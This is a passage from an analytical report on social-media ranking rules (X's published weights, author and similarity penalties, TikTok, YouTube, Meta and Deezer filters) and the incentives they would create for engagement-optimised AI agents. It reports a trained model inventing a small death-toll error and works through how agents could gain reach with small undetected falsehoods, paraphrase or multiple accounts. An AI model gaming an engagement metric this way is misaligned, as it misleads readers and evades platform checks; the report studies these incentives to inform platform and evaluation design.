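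The model processes many candidate posts together, but X blocks it from comparing them, so a post's score depends on the post and the user, not on the rest of the batch. With El and Zou's personas, a post can win just because the alternative is dull, whereas on X both posts might score too low for anyone to see them.

### The published weights

The January release left out the numerical weights, the training data and the trained model, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) points out. In May, X added a small trained version of the model that outsiders can run, but still did not release the production weights. Readers of the code could see that a predicted block lowered a post's score, but not how many likes it cancelled out.

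The August release included the weights. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because the company fears that spammers would use them to get around the rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code, as several commenters objected under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

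*X published the real rules of reach*, by the marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026), has the fullest list of August weights. The 2023 figures come from Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and ernests' *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, with the negative weights from the software vendor PostEverywhere. A dash means that these sources give no weight.

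| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | – |
| Visit to a profile | 12 | 0 |
| Quote | – | 5 |
| Share by direct message | – | 5 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Following the author | – | 4 |
| Each second of viewing | – | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
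| Mute | −74 | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single weight covered all negative feedback except reports. Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral* gives most of the same August figures but puts a follow at 8. That may be a multiple mistaken for a weight, because a weight of 4 is eight times the weight of a like.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that Twitter had already changed its 2023 weights once since publishing them, and that platforms tend to adjust them often. A model trained to do well under one set of weights could be poorly suited to the next.

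### Why a report does not cancel 468 likes

As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply probabilities for one viewer, not counts of what people have already done. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, a claim many people repeated after the August release and that comes from dividing 234 by 0.5. If 50 people report a post, the formula doesn't subtract 50 times 234. The reports affect the score only if they raise the model's predicted probability that later viewers will report the post, though they may also trigger moderation.

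A comment in the code adds that the weights allow for how common each action is. Rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the order at all. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 0.1% chance of copying its link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. With the August weights, these contribute

like: 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025
copied link: 20 × 0.001 = 0.020
report: −234 × 0.0001 = −0.0234

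The three end up about the same size, so the weights in the table don't mean that X values a copied link as much as forty likes. The frequency adjustment may also be why the penalty for a mute is nearly twice the penalty for a block, although blocking seems harsher.

codepointer makes the same mistake in explaining why controversial posts survive. The explanation multiplies invented weights by 10,000 likes and 100 blocks, and concludes that the volume of likes drowns out the penalty. X's formula contains no such volume. codepointer's other explanation holds up better: the model predicts few blocks from users who have engaged with controversial posts before without blocking anyone, so those users go on seeing them.

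The real penalty for reports is harsh, as posts A (10% like it, 3% reply, 1% report it) and B (8%, 1% and 0.05%) from the earlier example show. If the model predicts these rates correctly, the August weights give A a score of −2.14 and B a score of −0.03. Even B, which one viewer in 2,000 reports, falls in the band at the bottom. To get out, B would need a report rate below about one in 2,600. The limit for A is higher, at about one in 1,170, because its extra replies offset more reports.

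### What each set of weights rewards

Suppose four posts about the same event have the predicted actions below. All the probabilities are invented. The provocation also has a 0.05% chance of a mute and a 0.01% chance of a report, and the other three have no negative predictions. The 2023 scores leave out copied links and viewing time because the table of weights has no 2023 figures for them.

| Post | Like | Reply | Copied link | Viewing time | 2023 score | August 2026 score |
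|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provocation | 3% | 3% | 0.1% | 10 s | 0.346 | 0.172 |
| Handy guide | 3% | 0.3% | 0.8% | 10 s | 0.056 | 0.230 |
| Long story | 3% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 40 s | 0.056 | 0.210 |
| Crowd-pleaser | 10% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 10 s | 0.091 | 0.125 |

The crowd-pleaser would rank first in an engagement test that counts likes. The provocation ranks far ahead under the 2023 weights, while under the August weights the guide ranks first and the crowd-pleaser last.

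Provoking replies was the most effective way to raise a post's score in 2023, when a reply had 27 times the weight of a like. The weight took no account of tone, as ernests points out, so a furious reply counted as much as a friendly one. The author could raise the score further by arguing back, because a reply that the author engaged with had a weight of 75. According to codepointer, the 2026 code also ignores tone in quotes, so someone who quotes a post to denounce it still raises the score of similar posts.

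The August weights cut the weight of an ordinary reply to ten times that of a like, but still strongly reward provoking replies from mutual followers. When the user and the poster follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts, raising it to 20. The provocation then scores 0.622 and the guide 0.275, so starting an argument is again the best of the four strategies among mutual followers. An account can make the higher weight apply to more people by persuading them to follow back.

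Holding attention may add more to a post's score than the weight of 0.004 suggests. If the model estimates time in seconds, keeping a reader for ten more seconds adds 0.04, as much as raising the chance of a like by eight percentage points. That would favour long posts, slow reveals and text that is hard to parse. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns against comparing the weights this directly, since the model may rescale its predictions first. According to Foreground Digital, videos under ten seconds don't qualify for the separate quality-view weight, but that weight is small, at 0.05.

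People copy links to pass a post on, so the weight of 20 on link copying favours posts that make sense to someone outside the conversation. These include practical guides but also shocking rumours, and the formula gives a copied link the same weight in both cases. Teasers that send readers to the author's profile became less rewarding between 2023 and 2026, as the weight on profile visits fell from 12 to nothing.

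The negative weights penalise strategies that put off even a small minority. If the chance of a report on the provocation rose from one in 10,000 to four in 10,000, its August score would fall to 0.102, below all the others. El and Zou's test has no equivalent penalty. The weights penalise annoying people but not misleading them, so an invented statistic that nobody notices does not lower a post's score.

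### Rewards that arrive before any reaction

The examples so far have assumed that the model predicts correctly. In practice, a post's exposure depends on the predicted response, p̂, and its likes depend on both p̂ and the actual response, p. A creator can gain by raising either p̂ or p.

For example, a platform might have one free slot to fill for each of 1,000 users. Post C takes an unfamiliar approach, and the model predicts that 6% of viewers would like it, when 10% would. Post D copies a successful formula, and the model predicts 9%, when only 7% would like it. In an engagement test that showed each post to all 1,000 users, C would get 100 likes and D would get 70. A ranker that goes by predicted likes would give every slot to D, so C would get none. Without a trial audience, the platform would never learn that the model had underestimated C.

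The model bases its prediction for a new post on what the post shares with earlier ones, including its author. An established account can therefore receive a reward for past work as soon as it posts, and an imitator can receive one by copying whatever the model has learned to associate with success.

A well-trained ranker's predictions should be about right on average for the kinds of posts it has seen, which limits how much imitators gain. But an optimised agent changes the kinds of posts that appear. Suppose posts that begin "I was wrong about this" have done well because their writers really had changed their minds. An agent could put the phrase on everything, and the predictions for its posts would stay too high until the model had been trained on enough reactions from disappointed readers. How long the trick works depends on how quickly the platform retrains its model.

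It is less clear how quickly X's scores respond to reactions to a post. codepointer reads the January code as giving the model current engagement figures, so a post with 100 likes in its first hour could score differently after reaching 500. But X's description of the ranking model mentions only the user's history and the candidate posts, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds no like count in the score formula. If codepointer is right, early likes still raise the score indirectly, by raising the model's predictions.

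A ranking model trained on past engagement can also favour anger without anyone at the company choosing it. An expert comment in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026) argues that populist and right-wing actors get a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and disinformation, so a model trained on those reactions will learn to associate anger with people staying on the platform. This is a plausible reading of the design, but researchers can't confirm it from the published code and have to look at actual feeds.

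### What users say they want

The most careful comparison predates the new system. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranker would have shown each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

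The ranker's tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. The ranker's tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Readers felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranker's tweets, by 0.17 standard deviations. The results were broadly similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the tweets.

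Users did not want this anger much. Overall, they rated the tweets the ranker chose only slightly higher than the newest tweets (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they rated the political tweets it chose lower (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, so people can evidently spend longer on a feed without thinking its political posts are better.

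Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the same roughly twenty tweets per person, using the ten that each user most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Asking users what they wanted therefore did not by itself produce a civil feed, though breaking ties in favour of tweets without such hostility removed most of the problem.

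The newer system shows a similar gap. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared the ranked feeds of 715 X users with their feeds of followed accounts. They scored the posts on 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and surveyed the users on the same values. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) attributes this to people being more likely to engage with posts they disagree with. That would fit a ranker that gives replies ten times the weight of likes. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the study also found more ragebait in the feeds of people who identified as Democrats, though the cause is unclear.

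Neither study isolates the effect of the weights. In both, the comparison feed contained only posts from accounts the user followed, while X's ranked feed also includes posts from other accounts, so some of the difference could come from retrieval. Reordering a feed by the user's values comes closer to isolating that effect. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave people sliders for the same 19 values and ranked posts to match, in experiments with 141 and 250 participants. They compared the resulting order with the engagement order using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.06, which means that two posts picked at random were in the same order in both feeds about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated orders.

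These results affect how researchers should question an audience judge. If a persona answers as a thoughtful reader would in a survey, it will tend to reject the angry political posts that Twitter's ranker promoted, and the test will understate the pressure towards anger. Asking which post the persona would "like", as El and Zou did, comes closer to measuring engagement but still misses angry replies.

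### When creators adapt to the metric

All of these comparisons treat the supply of posts as fixed. When Facebook changed its weights in 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, warned that the change was making divisive content go viral and so giving publishers a reason to produce more of it. Milli and colleagues point out that if Twitter users had already adapted in this way, the newest tweets in their comparison would be angrier too, and the ranker's long-term effect would be larger than the one they measured.

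Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier work out the consequences mathematically in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. In a simplified version of their game, a creator chooses an amount of quality, q, and an amount of trickery, g. The platform's engagement metric is q + g. Readers value the post at 1 + q − g and leave if this falls below zero. Only quality takes effort to produce.

Every creator then adds tricks until readers are about to leave, which happens at g = 1 + q. A post with no quality can include one unit of tricks and scores 1. A post with two units of quality can include three units of tricks and scores 5. The highest-quality posts therefore also use the most tricks, and Immorlica and colleagues also find this positive correlation in their full model.

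Readers gain nothing from the extra quality in this version because the tricks cancel it out. If the platform picked posts at random, creators would have no reason to add either quality or tricks, and readers would get a value of 1 from each post instead of 0. In some cases, ranking by engagement also leaves users worse off than random recommendations in the full model. Ranking by quality avoids the problem in theory, but a platform can't observe quality directly and has to infer it from signals such as surveys, which creators may also learn to game.

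In the model, creators are assumed to know the metric and respond to it perfectly, which few people do. An agent trained on the metric might come closer, but the effort each task takes would be different. A language model can write fluent, well-organised prose with almost no effort, while checking a fact still takes work.

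## Integrity filters and demotions

Platforms also have rules for removing posts or limiting their reach, regardless of predicted engagement. A post can break these rules and still please nearly everyone who sees it, so a test of audience response alone can't measure the rules' effect.

### What TikTok removes and what it stops recommending

TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) reproduces the community guidelines that took effect in September 2025. TikTok replaced them on 24 September 2026 with a version that has clearer wording and structure, according to *TikTok投入逾400萬美元 擴大AI素養教育並測試新一代垃圾內容偵測系統* (黃, 2026).

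TikTok's automated systems check each video before it appears. They remove videos they classify as clear violations, such as those containing nudity, and send doubtful cases to human moderators. TikTok can also leave a video up but make it ineligible for the For You feed, the main feed of recommended videos. People can then find it only through search or on the creator's page.

TikTok's penalty for misinformation depends on the likely harm. It removes claims that could do significant harm, such as promotion of an untested treatment that might kill someone. False claims about treating the common cold stay up but are ineligible for the feed. Unverified claims about a crisis and posts that fact-checkers are still reviewing also stay up but are ineligible, which partly offsets the advantage of publishing before checking the facts. TikTok may also add a warning label or ask users to pause before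 sharing.

Under TikTok's rules, reused clips without creative edits are ineligible for the feed, as are "misleading claims meant to boost views or popularity". TikTok also bans automation that runs many accounts or sends repetitive content, and it treats posting large amounts of irrelevant material as spam.

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated scenes and people. 黃 reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated. The guidelines don't make a video ineligible just because AI made it, but TikTok removes AI media that mislead people about matters of public importance, for example by depicting a fake disaster or an endorsement that never happened. TikTok's definition of AI-generated content covers images, video and audio, so a caption written by a language model falls under the ordinary misinformation and spam rules.

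TikTok also plans to look at whole accounts. In July 2026, it announced a test of systems to detect accounts that post AI-generated spam about politics, finance or medicine (Southern, 2026, *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics*). At the start of October, the test was still a few weeks away.

### Lost income on YouTube and demotion on Facebook

YouTube's rules on mass-produced content are part of its monetisation policy and affect income instead of exposure. A channel can lose its advertising revenue if its videos seem to come from a template, with little variation between them. The policy's examples include slideshows with minimal narration and AI-generated videos that add nothing of the creator's own. Reviewers can't watch everything, so they may concentrate on a channel's newest and most-viewed videos.

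YouTube clarified these rules on 16 July 2026. The change makes it harder to earn money from emotionally manipulative videos or from AI avatars that discuss sensitive topics, but does not ban AI-generated video, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026). Losing income matters to someone who posts for money, but not to someone who wants to sway an election. An agent trained on views or likes would not learn from the penalty unless its reward included the lost income.

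Facebook demotes some posts. According to Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* (2025), the reduction in a post's distribution can depend on how confident the classifier is and how often the poster has broken the rules before. Meta makes borderline content, such as profanity or gory images, less visible to people who prefer not to see it, so a gory post can keep more of its exposure among people who like gore.

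Meta has withdrawn many of its published demotion rules. Its *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) lists fourteen that Meta removed in a single update in 2025, the year it replaced its American fact-checkers with user-written Community Notes. These included rules on sensationalist health content, unoriginal news articles, pages predicted to be spam and posts that spread suspiciously fast. Meta had dropped other rules earlier, including those on borderline vaccine content in June 2023 and low-quality videos that October.

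Meta may still demote some of this content despite the 2025 update. It explained only one of the fourteen removals, saying that it now uses personalised ranking for comments people are likely to report or hide. For many earlier removals, Meta had stated that it no longer reduces the content's distribution, but it did not say this about the other thirteen. One of the deleted guidelines covered repeat violators, yet Meta's page on demotions, updated the same day, still lists past violations as a factor.

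### Deezer's exclusion of AI-generated music

Since early 2025, the music-streaming service Deezer has used a detector to find fully AI-generated tracks and keep them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists, though users can still search for them. Deezer reported that by October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 such tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). The tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams.

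The exclusion may not explain this gap, because the first percentage is a share of new uploads and the second is a share of streams across the whole catalogue, including decades of familiar songs. New tracks by unknown human musicians would probably get a small share of streams too.

Fraud further complicates the comparison. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that the plays were faked to collect royalties, which can be done without recommendations. If 85% still held, real listeners' streams of these tracks would be only 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. Deezer has not published what that share would be without the exclusion.

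The figures also depend on what the detector can recognise. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the detector could identify only songs made with certain tools, and any AI track it misses remains eligible for recommendation and counts as human music. Deezer has also labelled AI music since June 2025, which may put some listeners off. In July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks used for fraud or not streamed for six months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*. Deezer could isolate the effect of the exclusion by exempting a random sample of detected tracks and comparing their streams with those of the rest.

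The exclusion has not stopped the uploads. Deezer received around 10,000 AI tracks a day in early 2025, according to The Decoder's *The flood of AI music*, so the number has grown about ninefold with the rule in force. Cheaper and better music generators probably explain much of the growth. But Deezer believes that most people who upload these tracks intend fraud, and they lose little when their tracks aren't recommended.

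Listeners alone would probably not have penalised AI music much. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of 9,000 people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test. On Deezer, however, only human-made songs can gain exposure from recommendations.

### How much extra response a harmful strategy needs

A simple model shows when such penalties are enough to make a harmful strategy unprofitable. Suppose an honest strategy has a response rate of p₀, a harmful one has a response rate of p₁, and both would otherwise get exposure e. The platform detects a harmful post with probability q and then multiplies its exposure by m. Removal before anyone sees the post means m = 0, and no penalty means m = 1. The harmful post's expected exposure is

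(1 − q) × e + q × m × e = e × [1 − q(1 − m)]

Multiplying by the response rate gives the expected reward, so the harmful strategy pays if

p₁ / p₀ > 1 / [1 − q(1 − m)]

If the platform detects half of the harmful posts (q = 0.5) and cuts their exposure by 80% (m = 0.2), the right-hand side is 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. The harmful strategy then needs a response rate about 67% higher than the honest one's to break even. The table gives the gain needed for other values.

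| Share of harmful posts detected | Exposure halved (m = 0.5) | Exposure cut by 80% (m = 0.2) | Post removed (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 11% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 82% | 257% | 900% |

If a platform catches only one harmful post in ten, such posts need only 11% more response to break even, even if the platform removes every one it catches, so harsher penalties can't make up for such poor detection. If the platform drops a demotion, m returns to 1 and any extra response is a net gain for the post.

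A demotion also has less effect the later it comes. If a post has already had half of its views when the platform cuts the rest by 80%, it keeps 60% of its exposure overall. With q still at 0.5, the gain needed falls from 67% to 25%. TikTok's automated systems may send videos with many views to moderators for another check. This concentrates moderators' time on the videos that could do the most damage, but by then those videos have already had much of their exposure.

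Filters also penalise honest posts by mistake. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* (2026) describes how TikTok removed a video in which a fact-checker gave advice on avoiding misinformation about conflict in the Middle East. TikTok's notice cited "violent and criminal behaviour", and the company rejected an appeal. If the platform wrongly flags a share f of honest posts, the break-even ratio becomes

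[1 − f(1 − m)] / [1 − q(1 − m)]

With f at 10% and the other values as before, the harmful strategy needs a gain of 53% instead of 67%.

Penalties on whole accounts are much stronger than penalties on individual posts. Suppose a platform detects one in ten harmful posts before anyone sees them, and bans the account at the first detection. The account will get an average of nine harmful posts through before the ban. An honest account that lasts for 90 posts gets ten times as much exposure, so the harmful posts would need ten times the response rate to get as many responses in total.

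### What platforms disclose about detection and demotion

Public figures for q and m are scarce. Meta's page on demotions does not give the size of any reduction. Even a published cut in a post's score would not be enough to calculate m, which measures exposure. When two posts compete for one slot, a small cut in score can remove all of the higher-scoring post's exposure, while a post that scores far above the others may lose none.

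The relevant measure of detection is recall, the share of all rule-breaking posts that the platform catches. TikTok reports that of the content its automated systems removed for breaking its rules in 2024, over 96% was removed before anyone viewed it. This figure measures speed, and it counts only content that TikTok caught. If 10,000 videos broke the rules and the systems removed 1,000 of them, 960 before anyone watched, TikTok could report 96% even though recall was 10%.

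To estimate recall, a platform could have people review a random sample of all posts, including those its filters had passed. The reviewers would still miss falsehoods they could not check.

### Falsehoods that go unnoticed

So far the model has used one detection rate for all harmful posts, but some falsehoods are much easier to catch than others. Suppose a platform cuts the exposure of detected posts by 80%, and three strategies would each get 1,000 showings without a filter. The response and detection rates are invented.

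| Strategy | Response rate | Chance of detection | Likes without a filter | Expected likes with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant falsehood | 14% | 90% | 140 | 39 |
| Small falsehood | 9% | 2% | 90 | 89 |
| Honest post | 8% | 0% | 80 | 80 |

The filter improves the ranking by moving the blatant falsehood from first place to last, but the small falsehood now comes first, just ahead of the honest post. Even without information about the filter, a model trained on these rewards would learn to avoid blatant falsehoods but to produce small ones rather than honest posts.

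One of El and Zou's trained models changed a death toll from 78 to 80, an error that a filter would probably miss. Their probe had the source article, so it could catch the change, but a platform would first have to find a reliable report of the same event. Death tolls also rise as news comes in, so a false figure of 80 may look like an update.

Even if someone noticed the error, the penalty might be light. TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* describes penalties as proportionate to the harm content can cause, and overstating a bombing's death toll by two is unlikely to hurt anyone the way a fake cure could. The rule against unverified claims about a crisis might apply, but somebody would still have to check the number.

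If a filter has a 2% chance of detecting a false number and cuts the post's exposure by 80% when it does, the false number still increases expected responses if it raises the response rate by more than about 1.6%. El and Zou did not test whether readers prefer 80 deaths to 78, so this error may bring no gain. But the filter would do little to discourage small errors that attract readers.

Language models could make small errors easier to catch. TikTok has started using them to extract claims from videos for moderators to check, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company's first steps in deploying more advanced AI systems for enforcement. A platform could run a check like El and Zou's on any post about a well-reported event. The check would be much less useful in the first hour after a bombing, when there is no settled death toll to compare the post with.

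## Diversity and repetition rules

X's model scores each post separately, so one account could take the top five places in a reader's feed. Re-ranking prevents this by making a post's final place depend on the other posts in the feed.

The simplest rules remove duplicates. *For You Algorithm Deep Dive*, a guide to the May 2026 code, says that if several accounts repost the same original, X drops all but one before scoring. After scoring, X keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation, as codepointer explains. An author who tells a story in a thread of ten posts can therefore get only one of them into a given feed, while ten separate posts could all qualify.

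Advertising can also affect the order of posts. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, describes a method that places each ad between two posts that X considers safe for advertisers and spreads the riskier posts through the rest of the feed. A post that quotes another gets the worse of the two posts' safety ratings, so quoting an inflammatory post to criticise it can change where the criticism appears.

### The penalty for repeated authors

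X sorts the candidate posts by score and, for each one, counts how many better-scoring posts the same author has in the pool. If that number is k, X multiplies the post's score by

m(k) = (1 − f) × dᵏ + f

where d is the decay and f is the floor. *X Algorithm Scoring* quotes this line from the January code, and the rule was still there in May. The August release added the values, a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.25, which *X published the real rules of reach* lists.

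An author's highest-scoring post has k = 0 and keeps its full score. The second keeps 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25, or 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. Every post keeps at least 25%, however many the author has in the pool. ernests found the same 62.5% and 43.75% in Twitter's older code, so this rule apparently carried over to the new system, although many of the weights on user actions did not.

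The table shows the combined score of several equally good posts by one author, as a multiple of the score of one post.

| Posts in the pool | Each post scored alone | Decay of 0.5, no floor | Decay of 0.5, floor of 0.25 (X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.94 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.00 | 6.50 |

An engagement test that scores posts one at a time would count all ten posts in full. With no floor, the ten would be worth about two, and adding more could never raise the total above two. X's floor makes the rule much more lenient, because each post after the first few still adds about a quarter of a full post. That makes extra posts worthwhile when a language model can write another in seconds.

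These are total scores, but exposure depends on how each post's score compares with the competition. Suppose each of the ten posts scores 0.30 for a reader before the penalty, and a post needs 0.10 to get into the feed. The first four get in, but the penalty lowers the fifth to 0.089, so it misses. If the competing posts are weaker and 0.07 is enough, all ten get in, because the floor stops their scores from falling below 0.075. The penalty therefore can't keep out an account whose posts all score more than four times the cutoff before it is applied, as a favourite account's posts might.

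### Does posting more backfire?

Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* concluded from the January release that the more an account posts, the less likely its followers are to see its posts. The formula supports this for the average post but not for the account's total. A new original post that outscores some of the account's others moves each of those down one step, but the account's total score still rises by at least a quarter of the new post's score. Posting more could still backfire in other ways, such as by annoying followers until they mute the account.

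Spacing posts out helps less than some advice suggests. The penalty applies only to posts in the same batch, but a batch contains everything X has gathered for one reader at one time, which can include posts written many hours apart. *X published the real rules of reach* is right about the batches but wrong to describe the posts in them as "minutes apart". A reader who opens the app once a day may have eight of an account's posts in a single batch, while one who opens it every hour may get the same eight one at a time, because X removes posts the reader has already seen.

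The penalty also depends on who likes the posts. An account that writes about football and cooking can have its football post ranked first for some followers and its cooking post ranked first for others, so each post keeps its full score for the followers who like it. Ten versions of the football post would gain much less, because the same people would like all of them. The rule therefore gives prolific accounts a reason to vary their subjects, which conflicts with the incentive from candidate retrieval to stick to one.

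The code shows X's settings but not how readers or creators respond to them. X could measure the effect on readers by turning the rule off for a random 1% of them. Creators would hardly notice a change affecting 1% of their audience and would have no reason to post more, so this test would reveal little about them. To measure their response, X would have to exempt a random sample of accounts from the penalty for all readers and see whether those accounts posted more often or became more repetitive. Even this would overstate the effect of dropping the rule for everyone, because the exempt accounts would gain partly by taking places in readers' feeds from other accounts.

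### The discount for strangers' posts

After the author penalty, X multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by 0.75. The second-best post from an account the user doesn't follow therefore keeps about 47% of its score (0.625 × 0.75), and needs more than twice the original score of a followed account's best post to match it. In feeds about a chosen topic, the out-of-network multiplier is 0.5.

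X also applies the 0.75 multiplier to replies and reposts by followed accounts, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. Because the author penalty comes first, a high-scoring reply can lower the score of the same author's original post. For example, a followed account might have a reply scoring 0.21 and an original post scoring 0.20. The reply counts as the author's best post, so only the 0.75 multiplier applies and it ends at 0.158. The original is penalised as the author's second post and falls to 0.125. Without the reply in the pool, it would have stayed at 0.20.

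X has a separate multiplier for strangers' posts shown to new users. Its August value was 0.00001, which would almost eliminate those posts, but X had this mode switched off by default. Bessi and *For You Algorithm Deep Dive*, both based on the code before August, wrongly describe the multiplier as a boost, although a boost would make sense for users who follow few accounts.

X has continued to change its rules for posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick's thread about a release after 24 November 2026, reports that the main feed takes only original posts from these accounts. X had also written, but not switched on, a 70% cut for such posts with more than 7 reposts per 100 likes. If X turned this on, a model trained to write posts that people repost could exceed that ratio and lose most of its reach among non-followers.

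### How a ranker penalises similar posts

The author penalty has no effect when ten different accounts post the same thing. For that, a ranker needs a measure of how similar two posts are, such as the similarity of their embeddings. A standard method is maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein proposed in 1998 for search results and summaries. The ranker fills the list one place at a time. For each place, it picks the post i with the highest value of

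λ × rel(i) − (1 − λ) × max sim(i, j)

Here rel(i) is the relevance of post i, such as its predicted engagement, and sim(i, j) is its similarity to a post j that the ranker has already picked. Because the formula takes the maximum, only the most similar of the picked posts counts. The platform sets λ between 0 and 1. At 1 similarity has no effect, and lower values favour variety.

Suppose a report on a bombing already has the top place, and two posts compete for the next one. The first is a near-copy of the report, with a relevance of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.95 to it. The second is an interview with a survivor, with a relevance of 0.7 and a similarity of 0.2. If λ is 0.7, the values are

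near-copy: 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.345
interview: 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.430

The interview ranks higher, although readers would be more likely to respond to the near-copy. The near-copy would rank higher only if λ were above about 0.79.

Some systems use a fixed limit instead. *Thoughts on Search Result Diversity* gives the example of allowing at most two results from any one website. This is easy to understand, but it blocks a third result even if it is excellent and quite unlike the other two.

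X's code includes a related method called a determinantal point process, which values a set of posts as a whole. In the standard version, two posts with scores q₁ and q₂ and similarity s have a joint value of

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − s²)

Two identical posts have a similarity of 1, so the pair is worth nothing. With the numbers above, pairing the report with its near-copy is worth about a sixth as much as pairing it with the interview. X adds a setting that balances score against variety. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives its value as 0.65, where 1 would favour score. X chooses the set from roughly the top 150 posts and then sorts it by the original scores, so similarity affects which posts are chosen but not their order. According to Bessi, this method was behind an experimental switch in May, and it is unclear how many users' feeds it now affects.

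### Many agents with the same habits

Similarity rules matter a good deal for optimised agents. If many people use the same language model, trained on the same reward, their posts about an event may be very similar. Each post then competes with the others for the same place in the feed.

In a hypothetical example, 90 agents post about one event, each in either an alarming or a sober style. Readers like 10% of the alarming posts they see and 8% of the sober ones. The ranker shows each of 1,000 readers one randomly chosen post in each style.

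| Alarming posts | Sober posts | Likes per alarming post | Likes per sober post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 | 1 | 1.1 | 80 |
| 70 | 20 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 70 | 5 | 1.1 |

When nearly all the agents use the alarming style, an agent gets far more likes by switching to the sober style, even though an engagement test without a ranker would favour the alarming style in every row. Switching stops helping at 50 alarming posts and 40 sober ones, where posts in both styles get two likes each. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait becomes less rewarding as it becomes more common.

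El and Zou's training had no such limit on repetition, and it reinforced a winning post even if the post resembled everything else the model had written. A diversity rule in a real ranker would probably have a weaker effect than the one in this example, which reserves a place for each style. If the ranker measures similarity by topic, it may treat a sober post and an alarming post about the same bombing as near-duplicates, and the sober style would gain little.

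An agent can also make its posts look distinctive without saying anything new. It could paraphrase, for example, if the measure is based mainly on wording. Mick describes a rule that would catch some copying across accounts. If ten accounts posted the same image, a feed would show only the post with the highest score. X had built this rule but not switched it on, and changing the image slightly might get around it.

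### Many accounts and invented details

An operator can avoid the author penalty by using several accounts. Under X's rule, ten equal posts from one followed account have the same total score as four unpenalised posts. If the operator spreads them over ten accounts that the reader doesn't follow, each keeps 75% of its score, and the total is 7.5. This assumes that retrieval finds all ten, which is less likely for new accounts with no followers or history. The operator also risks a ban for running a network. Similarity rules apply across accounts, so they would detect this tactic if the posts were close copies, but not if a language model made each one different enough.

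Similarity rules can also favour false posts. Accurate reports of a bombing tend to resemble one another because they contain the same facts, while a post that invents a second bomber differs from them. Suppose the ranker has already picked one accurate report, and the remaining posts all have a relevance of 0.8. The other accurate reports have a similarity of 0.9 to the first, and the invented story has 0.5. With λ at 0.7, maximal marginal relevance gives each accurate report 0.29 and the invented story 0.41, so the invented story ranks next. It would still rank next if its relevance were a fifth lower.

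The formula measures only how much a post differs from the others, so a true report of a second bomber would get the same advantage as an invented one. El and Zou's test has no ranker, so an invented detail gains nothing from being unusual unless the personas happen to like it. The test may therefore understate the reward for this kind of falsehood.

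## Personal matching compared with one generic audience

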